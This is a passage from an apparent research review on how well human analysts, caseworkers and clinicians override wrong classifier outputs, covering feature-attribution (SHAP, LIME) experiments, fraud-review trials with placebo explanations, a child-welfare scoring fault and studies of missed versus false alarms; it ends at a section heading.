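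Part of the gap may come from the incentives. Analysts earned four points for correctly judging a malicious email but only one for a harmless email, so they had reason to answer "malicious" when in doubt. They also didn't work at Microsoft, so they couldn't know which newsletters its staff subscribe to or which suppliers normally write to them. Security analysts say they use this kind of local knowledge to judge whether an alarm is real.

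Neither test had the mix of cases found in a real queue, since a third of the alarms and a fifth of the emails were malicious. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, note that intrusion detectors often have false alarm rates above 95%, and cite research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms common. Short tests with so many malicious cases may overstate how well analysts perform over a whole shift of mostly false alarms. Roden and Layman released a set of real alarms and a platform for running experiments because so few researchers had measured analysts' performance.

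### When the score is wrong

The analysts in these tests judged cases without seeing a model's score. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced rare evidence of what professionals do when the score they see is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also flagged a referral when the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close it. For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool displayed incorrect scores.

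Staff investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. They followed wrong flags less often than flags overall, but still investigated most of the referrals that were wrongly flagged.

The difference may also be chance. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in an extended analysis also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found only 41 wrongly flagged referrals. With about that many cases, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points either way. Their regression, which adjusted for the score, the allegation and the person taking the call, suggested the opposite, that a wrong flag may have made staff more likely to investigate, but this result did not meet their threshold for significance.

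There is much more evidence on scores that were too low. Because of the fault, 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a flag didn't show one, and staff investigated these about as often as the referrals whose flag appeared. Among referrals that displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, more than half of those with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

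Staff could evidently see risk that the displayed score had missed, but that risk may have been easy to see. The fault did not affect referrals at random, and the underestimated ones may simply have sounded worse on the telephone. Only a tenth of scores were off by more than five points, so many of the referrals that lost their flag still displayed a fairly high score. A score also counts as "wrong" here only if it differed from the one the model would have produced with correct inputs, and either score could have been a poor measure of the family's actual risk. The 43% is therefore only a rough proxy for the rate of correct overrides (r_FP).

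The hotline's tool displayed no explanation. Staff could open the underlying records, where the family's history was correct, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access mattered. They suggest that an explanation might have exposed the fault, or that staff might have trusted it and stopped opening the records. An attribution that listed "previous referrals: 0" for a family with many referrals would have looked wrong to anyone who had read the file, and an incorrect input is probably the easiest kind of error for an attribution to reveal. We can't tell from the county's data whether staff would have noticed.

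People can also go against a score without finding anything wrong with it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that covered 207 referrals. The county randomly chose which teams would see a risk score, and those teams looked at it only after discussing the case. The researchers found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In both, the team decided to act on a case it had meant to close. Otherwise, when caseworkers disagreed with the score, they explained it away by saying that it gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, or that it lacked context.

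Some of these objections were fair, since the model did not use the contents of the current report. Others came from misunderstanding the model. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's history contained only a single drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. A feature attribution would have corrected that belief, but it might not have changed the decision. Eiermann and colleagues did not measure which decisions were right.

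### The same alerts with and without SHAP

In the first of two experiments that Weerts and colleagues published in 2019, 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine learning course checked alerts from a random forest. Each alert was a prediction, based on five census features, that a person earned more than $50,000. The students always saw the five features, the model's score for that person and its average score. They judged each of ten alerts twice, first without SHAP values and then with them. Since each student judged the same alerts both times, differences in student ability or alert difficulty do not affect the comparison.

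Accuracy was 0.59 without SHAP and 0.61 with it (p = 0.35). Because a study can miss a real difference if it is too small, the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen margin. The data ruled out an effect larger than five percentage points in either direction.

The result still comes from only ten alerts. The test treats 978 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from 102 students judging the same ten alerts, so it overstates the certainty. The design also put SHAP at a disadvantage, because people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

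The students did change about 136 of the 978 answers, though, roughly 74 from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong. These counts are estimates worked out from the published test statistics. The changes nearly cancelled out, and they may have come from getting a second look rather than from seeing SHAP.

The researchers pooled false and true alerts into one accuracy figure and did not report how many of the ten alerts were false. If half were false and every changed answer was a new dismissal, SHAP raised r_FP by about 15 percentage points and w_TP by about 13. In a queue of 150 false alerts and 50 true ones, people would then dismiss 23 more false alerts and six more true ones. If every changed answer was instead a new acceptance, r_FP fell by about 13 points and w_TP by about 15. The truth is probably between these extremes. Accuracy is 0.61 in both cases, so it doesn't show which is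 closer to the truth, and that would matter a great deal to a merchant or a hospital.

SHAP did not make the work feel easier or harder. In a separate round, students rated their mental effort at 4.74 on a nine-point scale without SHAP and 4.81 with it, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than half a point. The screen showed only five features, so SHAP had little to simplify.

Afterwards the students discussed their results in groups and wrote 22 reports on how one could have told the false alerts from the true ones. They cited the person's features most often and the model's score next. They took a SHAP explanation as support for the prediction if it looked sensible, and mentally adjusted the score if it looked odd. One group thought it counter-intuitive that a capital gain had lowered a person's score, and concluded that the score understated the chance of a high income.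 An analyst would make the same kind of adjustment for the travelling customer's payment, but here it made the students trust the alert more. Explanations rarely changed their minds outright. Because the students wrote the reports from memory, they may have described how they thought SHAP should be used rather than how they had used it.

### A task with thirteen features

Weerts and colleagues ran a second experiment to deal with some of these problems. The 57 participants, mostly graduate and doctoral students with some knowledge of SHAP, checked a model's predictions that pupils had passed mathematics, using 13 features. They saw SHAP values for only one of two sets of alerts. All the information was on the screen from the start, so participants had no earlier answer to stick to.

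The researchers also wanted to know whether the effect of an explanation depends on how sensible it looks. If attributions help people catch errors, people should trust a prediction less when its attributions look odd than when they look reasonable. Before the main experiment, the researchers had 20 students say how much each feature value should count for or against a pupil, then measured how closely the SHAP values agreed with the students' judgments. In most of the cases, the model was right and the agreement was strong.

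In the second experiment, SHAP had no significant effect on accuracy, and there was no sign that its effect depended on this agreement. Although this experiment has the better design, its estimate is too imprecise to settle much about accuracy. For an explanation with zero agreement, the effect of SHAP on the odds of a correct answer could range from halving them to multiplying them by 2.6. (The statistical model lets the effect vary with agreement.) For a person who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that range covers accuracies from 42% to 80%. The researchers reported no equivalence test for this experiment, and with an interval this wide, one would not have succeeded.

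Participants tended to do worse on alerts where the SHAP values matched human intuition, whether or not they saw those values. This result (p = 0.026) did not meet the strict threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, the model and the participants may have been making the same mistakes. For example, both would misjudge a pupil who failed but resembled those who passed, and an explanation that matched the reviewer's intuition would give the reviewer no reason to reconsider.

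The explanations most clearly changed what people paid attention to. Participants had to give a reason for every answer, and the researchers compared how often those reasons mentioned each feature with and without SHAP. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. For another, 8 of 27 mentioned higher education with SHAP and 1 of 17 without. The reasons shifted like this on five of the 14 alerts. In one of the five, the feature (paid mathematics classes) had a SHAP value of only −0.01, while the largest values in the dataset were around 0.1. The researchers found no feature that people stopped mentioning when they saw SHAP.

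They selected these examples because the differences were large, which tends to exaggerate the effect, and some people mentioned a feature only to say they disagreed with its weight. Still, the pattern fits the first experiment. An attribution points reviewers to facts they might have overlooked. That helps if the overlooked fact is what makes the alert false, and does harm if the model was wrong to give it weight. Someone who sees only the attribution can't easily tell which is the case.

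### What the students could not have known

Both experiments used only alerts, so neither tested whether people can catch cases the classifier missed. They also had no placebo explanation, and because everyone always saw the score, neither measured how well people would do without the score.

Perhaps the most important limit is that the students had hardly any information the model didn't have. They saw five census features and had general ideas about age and income, but knew nothing else about the person, whereas an analyst may know that a customer is travelling. That would make a null result in these tasks about what one should expect, and it leaves open whether SHAP would help somebody who knows the customer. This is a reasonable argument for testing professionals, but it isn't evidence that they would do better.

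Weerts and colleagues concluded that SHAP alone is probably not that useful for checking alerts but might work better when combined with other techniques. They also worked on displays of similar past cases.

### Later tests

No published experiment appears to have repeated the 2019 design with practising security analysts. The experiments with fraud analysts come closest in method. Moosmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Eriksson and Grov in which ten analysts from security centres assessed SHAP and LIME explanations of alerts, but the study focused on the quality of the explanations.

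*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its assistant suggests which information to look at for a given network alert and uses SHAP to show the evidence for and against each type of attack. With it, 13 people improved their accuracy by 21.1% and cut their time by 24%. The researchers did not test SHAP separately from the choice of information, so the gain may come entirely from showing people fewer and better-chosen facts. None of the participants was a security analyst, and the assistant deliberately recommended no answer, so they had no verdict to overrule.

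In Bono's trial, a group of 56 professional analysts saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent with a short written rationale, which is a different kind of explanation from a feature attribution. The agent had made no mistakes on the emails Bono collected, so he changed the verdict on some of them and attached a false rationale to each. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless.

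| | With verdict and rationale | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email with a planted "malicious" verdict: correctly cleared (r_FP) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious email with a correct verdict: wrongly cleared (w_TP) | 12% | 18% |

The "No AI" column shows how often analysts cleared the same kinds of email without seeing the agent's verdicts. Both differences point towards more acceptance of the agent's flags, but they are small and neither is statistically significant.

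Bono concludes that the analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that alerts were malicious. The data are consistent with this but limited. Each analyst judged only one planted false alert, so the comparison has about 50 judgments in each group, and the true effect on r_FP could plausibly be anything from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise of 13. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

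The trial is also a hard test for explanations because Bono made sure that the false rationales did not obviously conflict with the emails, so analysts could not catch an error by finding its rationale absurd. Real mistakes sometimes do come with visibly bad reasons, as when an intrusion detector treats a remote desktop port as a sign of safety. The trial therefore measures whether a plausible wrong explanation misleads professionals, but it provides little evidence on whether an explanation that exposed the error would help them. It also cannot separate the effect of the rationale from that of the verdict, because no group saw the verdict alone.

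The planted false all-clears had a much larger effect. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict and rationale missed 46% of these malicious emails, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. Some of that gap may come from the order of the emails, because the agent's queue put these after the ones it had flagged, while the control group saw all emails in random order.

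## What happened when fraud analysts were given explanations?

The students in the 2019 experiments checked strangers' incomes and exam results, but two later experiments tested people who review payments for a living. Both later experiments used the online merchant described earlier and the same three analysts, who judged payments from the merchant's review band, where the model is uncertain.

### The 2021 experiment

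Jesus and colleagues sampled 1,300 payments from November 2019, half of them fraudulent. The analysts could approve or decline each one. They judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. These were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models that follows a payment down each tree and adds up how much each split changes the prediction. All three used the same display, which listed the six features with the largest contributions in plain language, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

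| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall (frauds declined) | False positive rate (honest payments declined) | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

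Seeing the score made the analysts about 15 seconds faster per payment (p < 0.01) but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points (p = 0.08). The drop in accuracy is significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.10, but not at the more common threshold of 0.05.

Analysts were 5.5 to 8.7 points more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but less accurate than with the data alone. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in recall or false positive rate. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain as statistically significant in the 2024 version of their follow-up, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The researchers had planned the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of half that size. Analysts were significantly faster with every kind of explanation than with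 the data alone, and not detectably slower than with the score alone.

The apparent gain in accuracy depends on the analysts' strangely poor results in the score-only stage. Random guessing would have been about 50% accurate, and the analysts caught only a quarter of the frauds. Pairs of analysts also agreed less often on the payments that all three judged, 63% of the time with the score compared with 77% with the data alone. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, fell from 0.41 to −0.02. However, the percentages are consistent with only ten shared payments, which would be too few to draw much from the drop.

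Part of the fall in accuracy comes from a difference in how much fraud the samples contained. The published rates imply that 92 of the 200 data-only payments were fraudulent, compared with 104 of the 196 that counted in the score-only stage. Analysts who approve most payments are more accurate when fewer of the payments are fraudulent. If half the payments in each stage had been fraudulent, accuracy would have fallen seven points, from 60% to 53%, rather than eleven.

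The results for SHAP were the most encouraging. With it, the analysts caught more frauds and declined fewer honest payments than in the score-only stage. But they declined fewer of both kinds of payment than in the data-only stage, so they may simply have been approving more.

The analysts also rated each explanation. LIME got the lowest ratings for helping them decide faster, and the researchers suspect that its explanations were too repetitive. Across the experiment, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107 features, and its most common one appeared in 45%. A feature that appears on nearly every payment does little to help an analyst tell payments apart. The choice of method also changed which features the analysts saw, since LIME and SHAP shared only 41% of their features on average.

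### A more realistic repeat

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, thought the first design was too unlike the analysts' real work. They kept the review band's actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 new payments per condition, and let the analysts escalate a payment, as they can at work. They also added the two placebo explanations, one with random features and one with irrelevant ones. The paper first circulated in 2022 and appeared at a conference in 2024.

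| Condition | Regret | Time | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 18.7% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 12.0% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
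| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 12.1% | 40.5% | 37.0% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 8.0% | 38.7% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| Random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 10.0% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 9.5% | 29.9% | 36.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

"Regret" measures lost revenue. The researchers counted every escalation as a correct decision because senior analysts usually reach the right answer, so recall here includes frauds that the analysts escalated.

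This time, the score raised the analysts' accuracy by almost six points (p = 0.03) and cut the number of payments they escalated by more than half (p = 0.003). Recall hardly changed, and almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from analysts declining fewer legitimate payments.

Adding an explanation to the score produced no significant change in regret, accuracy, recall, false positive rate or precision. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). They took six seconds longer with LIME, but that difference was not significant. A regression that controlled for differences between the three analysts and for the value of each payment gave similar results. The analysts declined significantly fewer payments with SHAP and LIME than with the score alone (p = 0.03).

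Recall was 49.3% with the score alone (about 37 of 75 frauds caught) and between 38.4% and 40.5% with each genuine explanation (28 to 30 of a similar number). The differences were not significant, and the analysts may have been more willing to approve payments rather than worse at recognising fraud. But a merchant that installed SHAP because accuracy was unchanged could not be sure it was catching as much fraud as before.

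The researchers added a ten-minute penalty for each escalation, and their description of the calculation suggests that the published average times include it. If so, escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds in the data-only condition and 13 of the 51 with the score. The analysts' own time then fell only from 44 seconds to 38, and most of the saving came from escalating less. Excluding the penalty, analysts were still slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter, taking 48 or 49 seconds with each.

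### Counting errors in dollars

Accuracy is a poor guide in a queue like this one. An analyst who approved every payment without looking would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the real analysts managed in any of the seven conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret (PDR), the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

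PDR = Σ [ 1(honest, declined) × (β + δλ) + 1(fraud, approved) × α ] × v ÷ Σ [ 1(honest) × (1 + λ) × v ]

Both sums run over all reviewed payments, and v is each payment's value in dollars. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so correct decisions add nothing to the numerator.

The key figure is the revenue available from honest customers. An honest payment brings in its own value plus λ times that value in later purchases. The researchers set λ at 3, partly because customers had returned an average of 2.3 times within a year. Approving an honest $100 payment is then worth $400 to the merchant.

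Declining that $100 payment by mistake costs the merchant an expected $80, less than the full $400 because the buyer may try another card. The merchant loses the sale with probability β, set at 0.5, and the customer's future purchases, worth three times the payment, with probability δ, set at 0.1. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment.

Approving a fraud costs α times the payment, which covers the lost goods, the card processor's surcharge and the longer-term risk of attracting more thieves. The researchers set this loss at three times the payment. (They print α as −3, but the formula only works if the loss is positive.) Approving a fraud thus costs 3.75 times as much as declining an honest payment of the same size.

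Suppose an analyst reviews four honest payments of $50, $100, $150 and $200 and one fraudulent payment of $100. The honest payments total $500, so the possible revenue is $2,000. If the analyst declines the $50 payment and approves the fraud, the loss is 0.8 × 50 + 3 × 100 = $340, a regret of 17%. If another analyst catches the fraud but declines the honest payments of $50 and $100, the loss is 0.8 × 150 = $120, a regret of 6%. Both analysts made two mistakes, so their accuracy is the same, 60%.

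In the experiment, the score raised accuracy by almost six points but lowered regret by only 0.6 points, because the mistakes it prevented were mostly ones that lost little money. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret of any condition. If all payments had been the same size, LIME's error rates would imply a regret of about 9.7%, so the reported 11.6% is probably due to a few large frauds that the analysts approved. Approving every payment would give a regret of about 13% on the same assumption, compared with the analysts' 9% to 12%.

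Some of the inputs are close to guesses. The researchers set β to 0.5 because they could not tell from their data how often a declined buyer comes back with another card. They tried other values for all the parameters, including a loss of one to six times the payment for an approved fraud, and found no combination that made the differences in regret significant. This makes the choice of parameters less of a concern, but there were still few frauds, and a handful of expensive ones can change the result whatever the parameters are.

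### Placebo explanations and confidence

The analysts did about as well with the placebo explanations as with the real ones. With randomly chosen features, regret was 9.0%, accuracy was 82.7%, and recall was the same as with LIME. The irrelevant explanations listed true but useless facts, such as whether the amount contained a 4 or whether the street address included "ave", with red or green assigned at random. Accuracy with these was 81.2%, and regret was the same as with SHAP. The analysts' decisions provide no evidence that the content of the real explanations helped them.

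Recall may be an exception, because it was lowest with irrelevant features. The published percentages imply that the analysts caught 23 of 77 frauds in that condition. A simple test comparing this with 37 of 75 gives a p-value of about 0.02, but one such result is not very surprising among this many comparisons.

Recall also fell when analysts were shown random features, which weakens the case that SHAP or LIME caused the fall seen with those methods. A likelier cause is something all five explanation conditions shared, such as an extra panel on the screen or the passage of time. The analysts may have become steadily more inclined to approve payments, since they approved 72% in the opening stage and about 86% in the closing stages, which were the placebos.

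The average time with random features was 11 seconds shorter than with SHAP (p = 0.08), which Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest is because the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos. This argument is weaker when the escalation penalty is excluded. The average times in the placebo conditions are then about 49 and 53 seconds, no shorter than with SHAP, so the analysts were probably still reading the panel.

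The analysts could tell that something was wrong with it. After each decision, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were and whether they had enough information.

| Condition | "I'm sure" (rating of 5) | Enough information (rating of 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% |
| With SHAP | 27% | 64% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% |
| With LIME | 36% | 68% |

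The increase in confidence over the score alone was significant for LIME and TreeInterpreter but not for SHAP. With placebo explanations, confidence fell back to roughly the score-only level, and the analysts rated the information as worse than in any other condition, even though they still had all the transaction data and the score. Practice alone would have kept confidence rising to the end, so it doesn't explain the pattern in the table. The analysts evidently found the genuine explanations more sensible than the fake ones.

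Explanations did not improve the analysts' decisions. Analysts felt most confident with LIME, even though it had the highest regret, so a merchant that evaluated explanations by surveying its staff would probably have chosen LIME. Analysts did not escalate significantly less often when they felt more confident.

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a similar mismatch in a document-matching task that stood in for assigning papers to peer reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's prediction, even though most of the participants shown highlights thought they helped. Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the fraud study, conclude that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making. The evidence from the fraud task supports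 a weaker claim, that nobody has shown a benefit on payments the model is unsure about.

In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described different habits. One found that explanations could point to parts of the data worth checking, but looked closely at them only if they consistently matched experience. Another gave up on explanations that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. The third read each explanation carefully, checked it against the data, and expected to get faster as trust in the tool grew. The researchers suspect that the experiment itself prompted some of this checking and that analysts would do less of it on an ordinary day, so the study may have exaggerated the slowdown. The analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the screen, and for a record of how accurate the explanations had been on past payments.

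### Was there anything in the explanations to use?

If the explanations contained nothing that helps to identify fraud, no analyst could have benefited from them. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tested this by using random forests in place of the analysts. They trained the forests to predict whether a payment was fraudulent from the same information the analysts had seen, with or without an explanation. This method measures how much usable information is on the screen, but it doesn't imitate how a person thinks.

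The stand-ins' regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with no explanation. The 90% intervals overlap heavily, so the test gives no clear evidence that any explanation added information. An explanation could still help a person by drawing attention to the right one of 112 features, a benefit this test would mostly miss.

Martin and colleagues also published a breakdown of the analysts' decisions in the three explanation conditions. Across the three, the analysts saw 223 frauds, of which they declined 71, escalated 15 and approved 137. The stand-ins would have flagged 54 of those 137, but also 91 honest payments that the analysts had rightly approved. At the merchant's assumed costs and with payments of equal size, flagging all of these would be well worth it, since 54 approved frauds cost as much as about 200 wrongly declined payments. Some of the evidence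 the analysts needed was therefore probably on the screen, but they missed it even with the explanations. However, the stand-ins were trained on 1,000 payments with known outcomes, while the analysts got no feedback during the experiment.

The breakdown also compares the analysts' decisions with the model's own. In the score-only condition, the model's regret was 13.3% and the analysts' was 9.2%. (The 9.2% is Martin and colleagues' recalculation, so it differs slightly from the 8.9% in the table above.) The gap was smaller with SHAP (10.9% against 9.7%) and almost vanished with TreeInterpreter (10.2% against 10.0%). These intervals also all overlap. The analysts may have improved on the model, but it isn't clear from the data by how much, or whether explanations made the improvement larger or smaller.

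When Martin and colleagues removed the transaction data and gave their stand-ins for analysts only the score and a TreeInterpreter explanation, regret barely changed, rising from 7.1% to 7.2%. With SHAP it rose from 8.1% to 9.7%, and with LIME from 10.3% to 15.2%. A short explanation might therefore replace some of the transaction data on analysts' screens and save them time. Nobody has tried this with analysts, who would no longer be able to check what the explanation leaves out.

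### Why the two experiments disagree

Showing analysts the classifier's score lowered their accuracy in the 2021 experiment, and adding explanations recovered most of the loss. In the later experiment, the score raised accuracy and explanations changed it very little. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to how the experiments were designed, mainly to their fraud rates. Analysts who expect about 15% of payments in this band to be fraudulent will approve too many when half are fraudulent. In the 2021 experiment, analysts approved about three quarters of the payments.

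This explains the lower accuracy throughout the 2021 experiment, but not why the score had opposite effects. To remove the difference in fraud rates, the next table shows each accuracy figure recalculated as if exactly half the payments had been fraudulent.

| Accuracy with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60% | 65% |
| Data and score | 53% | 69% |
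| With SHAP | 60% | 64% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56% | 64% |
| With LIME | 58% | 65% |

The disagreement remains and even looks sharper, because on this measure explanations did slightly worse than the score alone in the later experiment, while the reported accuracy shows almost no change. The analysts' expectations can't easily explain the reversal either, because they would have applied at every stage of the 2021 experiment, including the data-only stage. The effect of the escalation option is in the wrong direction to explain it. Counting every escalation as correct favours the data-only condition, where the analysts escalated most, so it makes the benefit of the score in 2022 look smaller than it was.

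Chance and practice are the most likely remaining reasons for the difference. The data-only and explanation results are fairly similar across the two experiments once the fraud rate is equal, but the score-only results differ by 16 points. A run of bad decisions on 196 payments in 2021 would make the score look harmful and the explanations seem to undo the harm. The 2022 result deserves more weight because it comes from 500 payments per condition and a realistic fraud rate, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

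### How much three analysts can show

Both experiments used three people because the merchant's account had no more. The analysts took part between their normal duties, which Chen and Talwalkar describe as a serious logistical problem. The researchers randomly assigned payments to the conditions, which controls for differences between payments but not for the fixed order of the stages.

The number of frauds limits the results at least as much. At a 15% fraud rate, a condition with 500 payments contains only about 75 frauds, and recall depends on those alone. For SHAP, the 95% interval on the change in recall runs from a loss of 27 percentage points to a gain of 5. Pooling the three genuine explanations narrows it to between a loss of 24 and a gain of 2. "No significant difference" is therefore compatible with anything from a small improvement to a loss that would do the merchant serious harm.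 These intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat every decision as independent when the decisions come from only three people.

Neither experiment measured overrides directly, because the analysts saw a score in the uncertain range but no verdict. Override rates can still be calculated by assuming a verdict, and the results are unfavourable to SHAP under either of two assumptions. If every payment in the queue counts as an alert, approving an honest one is a correct override. SHAP raised that rate (r_FP) from 88% to 89%, but it also raised wrongful overrides of true alerts (w_TP) from 51% to 62%. If the model is instead assumed to have passed every payment scoring below its automatic decline threshold of 617, declining a fraud is a correct override of a missed case. SHAP lowered that rate (r_FN) from 49% to 38%, and it lowered wrongful overrides of honest payments (w_TN)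 from 12% to 11%.

Analysts might use an explanation differently when the classifier is confident but wrong. A score of 900 gives them a definite prediction to dispute, and a bad reason near the top of the explanation's list could be enough for them to reject it. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore suggest testing explanations on very high and very low scores.

### Fraud studies since 2024

No later fraud experiment appears to have tested whether professional analysts make different decisions when they see feature attributions as well as the score. Recent work mostly reports what analysts think of explanations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for detecting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. Analysts found its SHAP charts slow to interpret because they had to know how the model defined its features. The developers then had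 a language model turn each chart into a short text, so that a ratio of recent to older credits became "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". Analysts said these texts helped them form an initial hypothesis faster.

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals reviewed explanations of suspicious cryptocurrency activity and rated those that traced a path of transactions well above lists of features. The ratings plausibly reflect analysts' preferences, but after the experience with LIME, they are weak evidence of analysts' accuracy. Gonzalez and Amo have announced an experiment that varies both the accuracy of a fraud detector and whether it provides explanations, but they plan to measure trust.

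Some developers are using software to do part of the work of checking a classifier's decisions. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examines whether disagreement between a fraud classifier and an AI agent investigating the same case can identify the payments a person should review.

The shortage of measurements also affects planning. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments, including a team of human analysts whose accuracy the developers had to assume. In the simulation, analysts refuse 85% of flagged payments from hijacked accounts but only 55% of those in which a criminal has talked the victim into paying. They wrongly refuse 3% of flagged payments that are legitimate, whereas the merchant's analysts declined 8% to 19% of honest payments, depending on the condition. The simulator's figure isn't necessarily wrong, because the merchant's analysts reviewed only borderline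 card payments. Still, its developers acknowledge that every staffing result depends on such assumptions. A larger experiment looks feasible, since Bono recruited 167 outside analysts to review phishing emails.

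## Are false negatives harder to catch than false positives?

The merchant's analysts approved more payments when an explanation appeared beside the score. This clears more false alerts but also lets through more fraud that the model scored too low. If explanations generally have this effect, they make missed cases harder to catch. Even without explanations, missed cases could be harder to catch because nobody looks at them or because a reviewer can't tell that anything is wrong.

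### Missed cases that nobody reviews

If analysts see only alerts, their rate of correct overrides on missed cases (r_FN) is zero, however good they are. Experiments often leave out missed cases too. The 2019 SHAP experiments used only alerts, and a later study of clinicians effectively did the same. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to read chest X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia. The AI was right 70% of the time. Because it always suggested a finding, all its errors were false positives, so the study didn't test whether participants would notice a finding that the AI had missed.

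Reviewers who look at every case can catch what a classifier misses. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested an AI on X-rays of children with a disease that makes bones brittle. On 86 occasions at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right 76 times. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and had reported one that wasn't there in the other 24.

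These counts depend partly on how many errors of each kind the AI made, so they don't show that misses were easier to catch. If the AI missed about twice as many fractures as it falsely flagged, radiologists who caught the same share of each error type would produce the same split. Comparing the two types requires knowing what share of each the radiologists corrected.

### The same picture as a miss or a false alarm

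Even those shares can mislead if one type of error happens to occur on easier cases. Two of the experiments in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, avoided this problem. People sorted pictures of tissue samples, made up of dark and light cells, from patients with an invented disease. Some participants, chosen at random, learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and the others learned that mostly light cells did. The AI adviser always gave the wrong answer for samples with 60% dark cells, so its error on the same picture was a false negative for the first group and a false positive for the second.

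In the first of these experiments, 198 participants rejected the AI's wrong advice about 75% of the time when it was a false positive and 79% of the time when it was a false negative, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.27). The second experiment had 243 participants, about a third of whom worked without the AI. It found a difference in the same direction that fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Vicente and Matute had expected people to resist false negatives more, since failing to treat a sick patient seems worse than retesting a healthy one. If the difference is real, false negatives are slightly easier to catch.

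The AI certainly made people worse at judging these pictures. People working alone misjudged only 4% of them, while those with the AI misjudged about a third in the second experiment. But the participants were not clinicians, nobody's health was at stake, and anyone could check the answer by looking at the colours. The participants also saw no explanations. The experiments are good evidence that whether an error is a false positive or a false negative doesn't by itself make much difference to how often people catch it, at least when they examine every case and both kinds of error are equally visible.

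### Experts shown both kinds of error

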